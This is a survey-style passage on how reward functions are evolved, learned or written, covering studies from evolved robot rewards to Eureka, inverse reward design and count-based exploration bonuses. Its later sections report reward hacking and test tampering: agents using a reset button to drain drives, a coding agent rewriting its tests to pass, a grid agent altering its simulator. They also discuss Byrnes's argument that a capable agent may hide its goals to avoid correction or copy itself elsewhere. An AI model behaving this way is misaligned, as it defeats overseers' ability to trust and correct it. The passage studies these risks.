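In 2008, Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya evolved rewards in small robots. The robots evolved rewards for seeing battery packs and other robots, which helped them recharge and "mate" by exchanging software. In 2011, Stefan Elfwing and colleagues evolved supplementary rewards along with the learning algorithm's settings. Kanagawa and Doya extended this work by letting the whole reward function evolve.

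### Rewards for reproduction and for the group

Kanagawa and Doya's agents have children automatically when their energy allows, so they need no reward for reproducing. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008), agents chose whether to mate. When they learned from a reward based on energy, they became less inclined to mate, so learning worked against evolution. The researchers solved this problem by adding a built-in reward for every mating. Because they added it by hand, the experiment shows why selection would favour such a reward but not how one would arise.

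A programmer can also make fitness itself the reward. In one version, an agent's reward at each step is the number of living agents, each weighted by the share of genes it has in common with the learner. A living agent with two living children that each carry half its genes receives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. Cousins and other relatives count too, so helping them can be worth a sacrifice. This reward follows genetic success closely, but the program has to know how every pair of agents is related, which no animal can sense directly. A limited agent also has trouble learning from it, since a child may be born long after the meals that made it possible.

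In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019), Wang, Hughes and colleagues evolved rewards for groups of unrelated agents. In the game Cleanup, five players collect apples worth 1 each, but apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. Cleaning earns nothing, so each player does best if others do it. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so players who pick everything quickly leave less for everyone later.

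Each player learns from the apples it collects plus an intrinsic reward, which a small neural network computes from the rewards every player has recently received or expects to receive soon. The network could, for example, penalize a player for getting more than the others. Wang and colleagues evolved the network's weights instead of writing such preferences by hand, as earlier researchers had.

Evolutionary theory predicts that cooperation will not evolve if each player carries its own reward network and meets partners at random, because selfish players benefit from others' cleaning without doing any themselves. Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. One matched players who had recently cooperated to a similar degree, so that cleaners played with cleaners. The other gave all five players in a game the same reward network and scored that network by the group's total return, but each player's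 policy still evolved according to its individual return. A reward network that makes some players clean can then spread because the whole group gets more apples, even if the cleaners get fewer than their neighbours.

Wang and colleagues report that shared reward networks overcame these dilemmas without hand-written preferences, and they suggest that social motives could have originated in a similar way. The mechanism is plausible, but the experimenters imposed much of what evolution would have to produce. They gave all members of a group the same reward network and scored the networks by group return. Policies also passed on what they had learned, which genes do not do. In nature, the closest equivalent may be a family whose members share many genes and survive or die together.

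### What the simulations assume

These simulations, like the Boxes experiment, can only evolve rewards for things the programmer chose in advance. Kanagawa and Doya's reward function has a weight for food and a weight for movement, so their agents could not evolve a liking for the sight of food or for places they had never visited. In Cleanup, the intrinsic reward depends only on what the players receive, so they could not evolve a direct liking for clean water. Ackley and Littman's evaluation network could reward a much wider range of things because it received everything the agent sensed, though the programmer had already sorted the world into plants, trees and carnivores. Real animals had to evolve the ability to recognize these things as well as the rewards for them.

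Researchers also fix the form of the reward function in advance. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, food brings the same reward to a full agent as to a starving one, because the formula has no term for energy. Animals eat less when they are full, but this formula could not have produced that effect, no matter how long the simulation ran.

The birth and death rules also involve choices. When Kanagawa and Doya raised the basic cost of living from 0.001 to 0.0015 energy units per step, 30 per cent of their populations died out, and at 0.002, 90 per cent did. They chose a setting at which populations reliably survived. This is a reasonable way to study evolution, but it leaves out the many real lineages that went extinct before they evolved good enough rewards.

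The simulations are most useful for testing whether an explanation could work. In Kanagawa and Doya's runs, selection acting only through births and deaths was strong enough to produce a reward for food within a few hundred generations. The programmers gave the agents a body that burns energy and a learning algorithm that could use the reward, so these simulations don't explain how animals came to have both.

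## Learning a reward function by gradient or by search

Because exhaustive search soon becomes impractical, researchers looked for methods that use the results of earlier tests to decide what to try next. Gradient methods work out how a small change in the reward would change the designer's score, then adjust the reward to raise that score. Evolutionary methods score a batch of candidates and produce the next batch from the best of them.

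### Adjusting the reward of a planner

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) introduced PGRD (Policy Gradient for Reward Design), which improves an agent's reward function during a single lifetime. Bratman and colleagues later built PGRD into their nested agents.

The agent has a model of its world and plans a few steps ahead before every action. Its reward is a weighted sum of features, such as eating a worm or visiting a neglected place. Planning turns the weights, θ, into a score Q for each action, and the agent then chooses at random, favouring high scores:

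μ(a) = exp(τQ(a)) / Σ exp(τQ(b))

Here μ(a) is the probability of action a, the sum runs over all actions b, and a larger τ makes the agent favour the best score more strongly. Because the agent chooses actions by probability, every small change in a weight slightly alters its behaviour and so the designer's average reward. The method can therefore calculate how that average changes with each weight. If the agent always took the action with the highest score, a small change in a weight would usually leave its behaviour the same.

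That calculation has two parts. One is how the designer's reward depends on the action probabilities, which ordinary policy-gradient methods already estimate from experience. The other is how the probabilities depend on the weights, which requires the gradient of each score. For a plan of n steps, that gradient is

∇Qₙ(o, a) = φ(o, a) + γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) ∇Qₙ₋₁(o′, b∗)

φ(o, a) lists the features of taking action a in situation o. T is the probability, according to the model, that situation o′ comes next, and b∗ is the best action there. The gradient for one weight is therefore the discounted amount of its feature that the agent expects to meet if it follows its plan, so the agent can compute it while it plans.

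After each action, the method makes two updates:

z ← βz + ∇μ(a) / μ(a)

θ ← θ + αrz

The r in the second line is the designer's reward, z is a fading record of how the weights influenced recent actions, and α is the step size.

Suppose the corridor mouse considers only its next action, τ is 1, and its critic has a weight of 1 for eating the crumb and 0 for stepping right. On the starting square, it goes left 73 per cent of the time. On one run, it goes right three times and eats the cheese, which is worth 5 to the designer. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.9, the update from its first decision alone raises the weight on stepping right by 0.1 × 5 × 0.9² × 0.73, or about 0.3, and lowers the weight on the crumb by the same amount. The chance of going right from the starting square rises from 27 to 40 per cent.

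Sorg and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the weights settle at a stable point, typically a local optimum. They also tested the method in a version of the Foraging world in which food is never more than six steps away. An agent that planned six steps ahead gained nothing from adjusting its reward, as expected for an agent with no relevant limits. At shorter planning depths, agents that adjusted their reward ate significantly more worms than agents with the same depth and a fixed reward.

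Agents at all planning depths approached the best possible result when the reward function had a separate weight for every combination of situation and action. When it instead used a few features for neglected places and actions, agents that planned three to five steps ahead got there faster, but those with shorter plans never did.

A good reward can, in principle, make up for any error in the agent's model if it has a weight for every situation and action. Sorg and colleagues tested this with a model that left out the walls between the corridors. The agents still reached the optimum, but learning took more than ten times as long, and deeper planning made it slower. The agent that ignored the model learned fastest. Without planning, PGRD is the same as an ordinary policy-gradient method, because the reward weights directly determine the action probabilities. A separate reward function is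 therefore useful only when planning gives the agent something it would otherwise have to learn directly from the designer's reward.

### Adjusting the reward of a learner

In a PGRD agent, the planning procedure stays fixed and only the reward changes. A learning agent is harder to handle because the reward changes its estimates, the estimates change its policy, and the policy determines what it experiences next.

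Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, followed this chain backwards through an agent's whole life to find how each reward value had affected the agent's fitness. They started from random negative rewards in the world with food in one corner and water in another. After more than 100 simulated lives, which took minutes, the learned reward did almost as well as the one Singh and colleagues had found by exhaustive search. But the method can't learn from a life without a single meal, so they had to change the reward at random after such lives.

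They also tested whether the optimal value function works well as a reward function. In a world with three rooms and a fixed goal, it did no better than random negative rewards. The corridor mouse shows why. If it received 4.5 on every visit to the middle square and 5 on every visit to the square beside the cheese, it would collect more reward by going back and forth between them than by eating the cheese and ending the run. Shaping avoids this problem because it rewards only the change in value.

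Researchers could then ask whether gradients would work for agents with large neural networks. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, answered with two nested updates. The policy, with parameters θ, learns from the task reward plus a learned reward, with parameters η:

θ′ = θ + α ∇θ J(task + learned)

J is the expected return from the rewards in brackets. The learned reward then follows the gradient of the task return alone:

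η′ = η + β ∇θ′ J(task) × ∇η θ′

The first factor in the second update measures how a small change in the new policy parameters would change the task return. The second factor measures how a small change in the learned reward would have changed those parameters. The update raises the learned reward for an action if a higher reward would have made the policy choose that action more often and the action tends to lead to a high task return. Computing the first factor exactly would require a fresh episode with the new policy, so Zheng and colleagues reused the old episode and corrected for the difference between the two policies.

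They added the method to A2C, a standard learning algorithm of the time, and trained it on 15 Atari games. The learned reward improved the score on all 15, by more than 10 per cent on nine. It also did better on 13 games than a small constant bonus for staying alive. However, the gain is probably exaggerated, because they reported the best of several settings of the new method for each game but kept the A2C agent at its default settings.

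A second experiment used five simulated bodies that had to learn to move, with the task reward held back and given every 20 steps. Here the researchers did not tune the settings for each body. The learned reward helped on four bodies and hurt on the fifth, a four-legged "ant". Zheng and colleagues also trained policies on the learned reward alone. On three of the five bodies, these did about as well as policies that received both rewards, so the learned reward captured much of what the task required. The agents are now old, but the two-level update remains an important idea in this line of research.

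### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

The 2018 method learns a reward during one agent's life on one task, so it can't capture what many lives have in common. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) returned to the original form of the optimal reward problem, in which only the reward function carries over from one life to the next. A recurrent neural network computes the reward from the whole history of the life so far, including earlier episodes. The agent learns from this reward alone, while gradient updates adjust the network to increase the task reward over the entire life.

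One of their worlds contains three objects. In each life, the value of A is a random number between −1 and 1, B is between −0.5 and 0, and C is between 0 and 0.5. An agent that always goes to C earns 0.25 per episode on average. An agent that tries both A and C and then keeps going to the better one earns about 0.40 per episode after the trials. Trying A earns 0.25 less on average than going to C, and the agent makes up that loss within two later episodes on average. The learned reward led new agents to follow almost exactly this second strategy. It encouraged them to try A and C once each and then return to the better one, and it penalized going to B.

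In a second world, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. Shortly before each swap, the learned reward began to penalize the agent's current choice, so the agent became less committed to it and adapted faster. In a third world, the agent had to find a key before it could open a box, and agents that learned from the task reward alone never opened one. When Zheng and colleagues removed the life history from the reward network's input, performance fell in all these worlds. A reward that depends only on the present situation can't encourage an agent to try something once and then discourage it from trying again.

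They then tested whether the learned reward would help agents that differed from those used in training. It helped agents whose left/right and up/down actions were reversed, and agents with four extra diagonal moves. It also helped Q-learning agents, although the researchers had trained it with a different learning algorithm. The reward depends on where the agent ends up, regardless of which action took it there.

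Zheng and colleagues compared the learned reward with RL², a method that carries over a whole trained policy. RL² did better when nothing had changed, because its agents could already find their way around from the first episode, but it did poorly when the meaning of the actions changed. Zheng and colleagues describe the difference as knowledge of "how" to behave versus knowledge of "what" to do. This evidence is encouraging given Booth and colleagues' finding that hand-tuned rewards can fit one algorithm too closely. Still, the tests changed the agent's body and learning method but kept the task the same, with the same kinds of objects in the same small grids.

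### Searching over programs

A gradient method can only adjust numbers in a formula the designer has already chosen. Genetic programming changes the formula itself by mutating and recombining small programs and keeping those that score well.

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to the world with food and water. When programs could use only hunger and thirst, the best one beat the reward from exhaustive search because it did not have to choose from a coarse list of values. Adding the agent's position improved the result slightly. This is a small exception to the expected division of labour between reward and learning, since the locations of food and water change from one life to the next. Position may have helped because food and water are always in corners, so a reward for being near any corner might be useful. Adding up to four meaningless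 random inputs slowed the search only a little. These were early results from one small world.

Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, searched for programs that generate curiosity by adapting the agent's reward signal. The programs combine neural networks with parts such as memory buffers and custom loss functions, as hand-written algorithms do. Alet and colleagues chose programs because methods that transfer neural network weights had worked only between very similar tasks. Their search produced two new curiosity algorithms that matched or outperformed published ones on problems ranging from grid navigation to controlling simulated legs and landing a spacecraft. These problems were more varied than those in the experiments of Zheng and colleagues.

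### A reward that agents could fill themselves

A search evaluates a reward by how well agents perform during the search, so it may miss a weakness that appears only when agents have new options. Two 2026 preprints by the same author tested for such a weakness, the first in a reward written by hand and the second in a reward found by search.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts an episode at 0.5, can grow a little with every step, and falls when the matching event occurs. The drive D is the sum of the squared needs, and the reward is the fall in D from one step to the next, which Metoyer added to the task reward. As with shaping, the sum of these rewards over an episode depends only on the starting and final drive, so an agent can never collect more from them than its starting drive of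 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

The tasks came from MiniGrid, a collection of grid puzzles. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents learned with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. Metoyer then gave them an action that reset all three needs to zero. Using it at the start gives the full reward of 0.75 at once, but on 200 sampled layouts of each puzzle, Metoyer found a way to solve the task that gave more than 0.75 in total. The best plans were to use the reset once or twice and then go to the goal.

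The agents did not learn those plans. With the reset action, they solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second puzzle, KeyCorridorS3R1, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs instead of 20 of 20. They behaved almost at random, picking up the key in most episodes but seldom opening the door. One reason is that, under the formula, picking up a key relieves almost nothing once the needs are close to zero, so the reward no longer guides the agent towards the door. That explains why the added reward stopped helping, but not why agents did worse than with no added reward. With the settings for which Metoyer makes this comparison, agents with only the task reward succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, and agents with the added reward and the reset action succeeded in 1.

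Penalising each button press fixed the problem. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, agents solved 3 of 20 runs, and with a penalty of 0.1 they solved all 20. A search for the best behaviour in a simplified grid suggested that pressing stops being worthwhile at a penalty of about 0.011.

Metoyer pre-registered the predictions and tests before each round of experiments and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed. One failed hypothesis was that a formula for the temptation to drop a key and pick it up again would predict how often agents did this.

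### A search tested on a new task and a new shortcut

The first preprint left open whether a search would have found a better reward than the hand-written one. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (November 2026) kept the same type of reward but used a search to choose its numbers. The reward has four drives, for a new view, a pickup, a drop and a toggle (changing a door or opening a box). Each drive has a weight, an amount of relief and a rate at which the need refills, so the search sets twelve numbers.

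Metoyer compared two ways of choosing them. CMA-ES, an evolutionary optimizer, draws candidates from a probability distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. The other method drew 120 candidates at random, the same number that CMA-ES tested. Metoyer used each candidate to train three agents on DoorKey and three on a second puzzle, UnlockPickup. A candidate's score was its agents' average success rate over all of training, so it scored well if they learned early. Metoyer then used the three best candidates from each method to train ten new agents per puzzle, and the candidate that did best on these new runs became the method's winner. Metoyer publicly committed to the plan before there were any search results. The search used about 3 billion simulated steps, compared with 216 billion for Boxes, and the entire project cost about 29 dollars in cloud computing.

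The final test added a puzzle, KeyCorridorS3R2, that the search had never used. The table gives the average success rate during training and the number of runs, out of 20, in which the agent ended up solving the puzzle reliably.

| Added reward | Held-out puzzle | DoorKey | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 (0) | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) |
| Novelty bonus | 0.064 (0) | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) |
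| Found by random draws | 0.298 (0) | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) |
| Found by CMA-ES | 0.457 (4) | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) |
| Hand-written reward from the first preprint | 0.768 (20) | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) |

On the held-out puzzle, the CMA-ES reward beat the random reward, the novelty bonus and the task reward alone, as Metoyer had predicted. But it led to a solution in only 4 of 20 runs, while the hand-written reward did so in all 20. The hand-written reward for this puzzle counts only picking up the key and opening the locked door, so its author had already chosen the events that matter. On UnlockPickup, where the hand-written reward used the same general events as the others, it did much worse than the CMA-ES reward.

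The tests showed no difference between CMA-ES and random drawing on the two training puzzles. Metoyer suggests that only a few choices matter, such as a positive weight on pickups and toggles, and that 120 random draws are enough to find a good combination.

Metoyer retrained agents with the CMA-ES reward on DoorKey, with and without a reset button that emptied all four needs without penalty. With the button, the average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of runs solved fell from 20 to 4. Agents with no added reward had a higher success rate, 0.286, although they used different random seeds. Metoyer had predicted the drop from the reward's weights before running the test. The four weights add up to a drive of 0.64 at the start of an episode, and a single press gives the agent all of it as reward. Agents with the button collected an average of 0.637 from their drives per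 episode, almost the maximum possible.

This is a single-author preprint with one held-out puzzle, one learning algorithm and small grids. The tampering test also used a single puzzle. Its largest effects are big enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show how often searched rewards fail in this way.

### What a found reward inherits from its search

The CMA-ES reward reflects the two puzzles it was optimized on. The agent earns reward for its first pickup, first drop and first toggle of each episode, and after that only for new views. That suits puzzles in which the agent fetches one key and opens one door, but the held-out puzzle has several doors. Metoyer suggests, without having tested it, that agents use up the toggle reward on a door that doesn't matter before they reach the locked one.

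A search partly selects for luck, because the highest scorers among many noisy candidates tend to be lucky ones. This would explain why all three CMA-ES finalists in Metoyer's experiment scored lower on fresh runs than during the search, but not why all three finalists from the random draws scored higher. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took a greater risk of selecting for luck by scoring every candidate on a single random seed. The candidates were schedules for changing the weights on three rewards during training. The rewards were for causing any change, for novelty and for being near the goal.

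On a small DoorKey grid, schedules from all four evolutionary algorithms averaged 0.672 to 0.744 over ten seeds, against 0.668 for the task reward alone. On a KeyCorridor puzzle, the CMA-ES schedule scored 0.902 against 0.871 for the task reward. Two other algorithms produced schedules that scored 0.266 and failed completely on seven of the ten seeds, presumably because they were fitted to the one seed used in the search. The researcher had expected from infant development that the reward for causing change would come first, but the schedules put novelty first. Because the search used a single seed and the gains were small, this is weak evidence about the order in which motives should appear in a developing animal.

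A wider search may leave fewer of these marks on a reward. Alet and colleagues' programs worked on several dissimilar problems. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh, Satinder Singh, David Silver and others published a method that finds an entire learning rule, rather than only a reward, from a population of agents in many environments. According to Metoyer's summary, the rule beat existing rules on Atari games and several algorithms on benchmarks not used to discover it.

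A wide range of search environments would not by itself have protected the CMA-ES reward from the reset button, because none of them had one. Metoyer recommends including the exploits that a designer can anticipate, but even that may not be enough with drives of this type. Relieving a need is rewarding only if the need has a positive weight, and then emptying it with the button gives at least as much reward as relieving it by the proper event. The search could discourage pressing the button only by giving some other need a large enough negative weight, which would also change what the agent is rewarded for in ordinary play. Penalizing button presses avoids this problem, but requires the designer to know that the button exists.

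## Reward functions written by people and by language models

In the experiments so far, a program could count what the designer wanted, such as meals eaten or puzzles solved. Nobody can write such a count for how helpful an answer is or how comfortable a way of walking is. Designers of robots and language models therefore often rely on a proxy reward, a reward function that stands in for an objective they can't state exactly.

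### Four sources of reward

The oldest source of reward functions is a hand-written rule. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated walker, whose reward is calculated from its condition and movements by adding points for staying upright and moving forward and subtracting points for effort. Such rules often fail because the designer leaves something out and the agent finds an unintended way to collect reward, known as reward hacking. In one racing game, a boat circled on the spot collecting points instead of finishing the race. A rule can also suit some people and fail others. According to Microsoft's *Inferring rewards through interaction*, older adults click on clickbait more often, so a recommender that learns from clicks will show them more of it. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92 per cent of reinforcement learning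 researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89 per cent said the results were less than optimal.

A reward model is a neural network that learns a reward function from human judgements. People compare two answers, or two clips of behaviour, and pick the better one. The network gives each a score R, and a common formula turns the scores into a predicted choice:

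P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. If they actually choose it 90 per cent of the time, training widens the difference in scores to about 2.2. The trained network can score any new answer, and a language model then learns with that score as its reward. The scores are least reliable for answers unlike those that people compared, and a model trained to get high scores may well produce such answers. The raters also judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that this limits what an agent can discover, because it gets no reward for a good strategy that the raters underestimate.

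An answer checker tests an answer automatically by comparing it with a known solution, running software tests or verifying a proof. It usually returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mathematics program AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof system. Checkers work only for tasks whose answers can be tested automatically, and an agent may be able to tamper with the check. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) describes a coding agent that could earn full reward by replacing its tests with ones that always pass.

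The grader can also be a language model. Given instructions or written principles, it scores an answer or chooses between two. Some designers use these choices to train a reward model. Models that process images can score how well a robot's situation matches a description of its task. Model graders are much cheaper than human ones, but their mistakes become part of the reward. Like human raters, they usually judge an answer without seeing its consequences, so an agent may learn to write answers that are merely convincing.

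### A language model that writes the reward

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to write reward functions. GPT-4 received a description of a task and the source code of the simulated environment, without its reward, and wrote 16 reward functions as short programs. The system trained a robot with each one, measured each robot's task score F, and kept the best program. GPT-4 then received that program and a record of how each part of its reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. Each search had five such rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task.

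For example, GPT-4 corrected a reward program for a robot hand that turns an object. An early version added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, so the hand earned more by staying away. A later version replaced this with a term that grows as the distance shrinks, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot. They report that its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52 per cent. The 83 per cent seems to include ties, since it matches the 24 tasks on which Eureka equalled or beat the experts. The experts had designed the tasks, and the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to their rewards, so the comparison didn't favour Eureka in that respect. However, Eureka could test up to 400 candidate rewards per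 task.

Eureka did better with two rounds of 16 programs than with a single round of 32. Leaving out the record of the reward's parts lowered its average score on nine of the tasks by 28.6 per cent. It also did better when it started from the experts' rewards, even poor ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward.

*Eureka* used a March 2023 version of GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it still matched or beat the experts on most of the nine tasks, so the method doesn't depend on GPT-4. *STRIDE*, the 2025 paper on humanoid robots, uses a similar loop and reports better results than Eureka's.

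### Deliberate and accidental gaps

Eureka searches for a reward that differs from the task score because the score is often hard to learn from directly. The difference is meant to help a limited learner, as in the experiments of Sorg and colleagues. The designer can test this by checking whether the trained robot gets a higher task score.

The task score may miss what people want. Ma and colleagues also trained a humanoid to run using a person's written comments in place of the score. They showed 20 people videos of this runner and of one trained with Eureka's best original reward. A large majority preferred the runner trained with comments, which was slower but had a safer, more stable gait. The score had evidently, by accident, left out something viewers cared about, and no search guided by the score could have revealed the omission.

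A deliberate gap between reward and objective becomes unnecessary once the agent can pursue the objective directly. An accidental gap is likely to do more harm as the agent improves, because the agent finds more of the loopholes the designer overlooked. A deliberate gap can become an accidental one if the designer keeps the same reward for a stronger agent. For example, the Acrobot reward for height would have given a skilful arm a reason never to reach the line.

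### The written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that an agent could allow for accidental gaps in its reward function by treating the function as evidence about what the designer wanted. They point out that Singh and colleagues studied limited agents, whereas their own problem involves a limited designer.

In the central example of "Inverse Reward Design", an engineer, Alice, builds a robot, Rob, to reach a target over dirt and grass. Suppose she gives Rob 10 for reaching the target, −1 for each square of dirt and −3 for each square of grass. She doesn't think of lava, so a lava square counts as 0. Rob then faces a map where the short route crosses two squares of dirt and two of lava, while a detour crosses six squares of dirt. The short route earns 8 and the detour earns 4, so if Rob takes the reward literally, it drives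 into the lava.

Inverse reward design assumes that a designer is likely to choose a reward function if it leads to behaviour that is good by her true objective, in the environment she had in mind:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

w̃ is the set of weights Alice wrote, and w is a candidate for her true weights. φ̃ counts the squares of each kind on the route that w̃ produces on the training map. A larger β means a more reliable designer, and ∝ means "proportional to". Rob uses Bayes' rule to turn this into a probability for each candidate objective.

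The training map has no lava, so φ̃ contains no lava squares. Three candidates could agree with Alice's weights on everything except lava, which they value at −10, 0 and 10 respectively. All three explain her choice equally well, so if each starts with a probability of one third, each keeps it. A candidate that valued grass above dirt would become less likely, because Alice's reward keeps Rob off the grass.

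Even knowing this, Rob would still take the short route if he maximized the average reward, because the average value of lava across the three candidates is 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their robot plan for the worst candidate. The short route is then worth 10 − 2 − 20 = −12, while the detour is worth 4 under every candidate, so Rob takes the detour.

In their simulations, 5 per cent of the test map was lava, and robots that used this method entered it less often than robots that took the reward literally. This held even when lava appeared only as an unfamiliar pattern in 50 sensor readings. Both kinds of robot did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled the robots that took the reward literally. For the other robots, the inference became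 harder because it relied on behaviour planned from the classifier's labels, which are not a simple weighted sum of the sensor readings.

The same caution would keep Rob away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. The inference could mislead Rob if Alice's reward worked badly even on her own training map, because it assumes that the designer approximately solves the reward design problem of Singh and colleagues. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, keeps this assumption. The candidates must also include something close to the true objective. The experiments used simulated designers whose errors followed a simple pattern.

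### Reward from the world, corrected by the user

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that agents would eventually have to ask the designer further questions. Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that users keep correcting. They want agents to learn from grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. For example, a user who eats a cake and says whether it was tasty gives a grounded reward, while an expert who approves the recipe in advance gives a prejudgement.

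Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and returns a single number as the reward. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken if the user wants to get fitter, or on exam results if the user wants to learn Spanish. The network is then adjusted according to how satisfied the user reports being. Silver and Sutton note that this feedback can be seen as the agent's overall objective, and the grounded reward as an intrinsic reward that serves it. That makes the proposal a version of the optimal reward problem, with user satisfaction in place of the fitness function. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning.

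Byrnes agrees that powerful agents will learn mainly from experience, but argues that this plan does not solve the alignment problem of how to make an AI system pursue what its makers intend. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from changing its goal.

Byrnes acknowledges that these examples leave out the user's corrections, but he argues that correction will eventually stop working. Designers now train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again. He thinks this will keep working for a while, but that an agent that plans well enough, and wants something its designers don't, will anticipate the correction and plan around it, perhaps by hiding what it wants.

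Byrnes adds that a planning agent chooses between plans with its value function, which can differ from the reward function in new situations. For example, people may avoid an addictive drug because they judge taking it to be bad, even though they expect it to be rewarding. The reward can correct the agent's estimate of a plan only after the agent has carried it out, which is too late if the plan was to rewrite the reward function or copy the agent elsewhere. He also expects such agents to lack both the social drives that make most people care about others and the habits that language models pick up from human text.

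The paint shaker is a plausible extension of known cases of reward hacking. The prediction that correction will fail is harder to assess, because it depends on how well future agents plan and on what they come to value. Silver and Sutton offer only a sketch, and claim that grounded rewards can be compatible with agents that users can steer. The disagreement is largely about whether users can keep correcting an agent that plans very well.

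### How much a fixed proxy must contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, analyse what happens when nobody corrects the reward. In their example, a coding agent maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would do little harm because it could hardly write a change the company would accept.

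They compare two baselines, both measured by the designer's true preferences. One is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the world or those preferences, such as a robot that falls over and lies still. The other is the expected result when a highly capable agent maximizes a reward function unrelated to the preferences, which they take to be much worse. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between the two. To stay at or above V, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true preferences:

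bits ≥ (1/p) × [V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))]

ε is the result of maximizing an unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation, and p is the highest average chance a capable agent has of being able to bring about any particular outcome. If V is 0.5, ε is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is easily manageable. But Marklund and colleagues estimate that describing one safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer would need millions or billions of alternatives because any one of them may be unattainable. The formula is proven, but the conclusion that safe proxies are impractical depends on these rough estimates.

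The result also depends on strong assumptions:

- The designer fixes the reward function before the agent learns about its environment.
- The reward depends only on outcomes, however the agent brings them about.
- The agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
- What the designer prefers is independent of which outcomes the agent can bring about.
- The value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other.

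The last assumption is the least realistic, because a designer who dislikes a blackout in one town will also dislike one in the next town, and reward models learn from such similarities. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes with the same value. The formula stays the same, but p becomes the chance of reaching a group, so large, easily reached groups would greatly reduce the information needed. Marklund and colleagues argue that this wouldn't help much in the coding example, because similar outcomes tend to be either all attainable or all unattainable.

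Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent pursues it only to a limited degree. Developers already apply such limits when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning or stop training early. These limits reduce the harm from an accidental gap between the proxy and the intended goal, but they also reduce what the agent can achieve. The theorems don't cover a reward function that people keep updating, as Silver and Sutton propose, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when such updating would prevent a catastrophe.

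## Curiosity and novelty bonuses

A reward that stands in for people's wishes needs somebody to express those wishes, in a formula, a comparison or a complaint. An agent can work out a reward for exploring from its own experience, without any information about what people want. Designers usually add this exploration bonus to the task reward:

r = e + i

Here e is the task reward and i is the bonus. In the corridor, the bonus gives a mouse that has found only the crumb a reason to try the other direction. The main methods for computing i reward the agent for reaching rare situations, making wrong predictions, improving its predictions, or controlling what happens next.

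### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on N, the number of times the agent has taken an action in a given state. A common choice is β/√N, where β sets how much exploration is worth compared with the task reward. Some researchers have used β/N instead. With β at 1, the bonuses are:

| Visits | β/√N | β/N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Suppose the mouse has stepped left 100 times, eating the crumb each time, and has stepped right once and found nothing. With β at 2, going left is worth 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 and going right is worth 0 + 2 = 2, so it goes right. The squares further along are even less familiar, and their bonuses lead it towards the cheese. If the step right led only to a dead end, the bonus for going right would fall to 1.15 after three tries, and the mouse would go back to the crumb.

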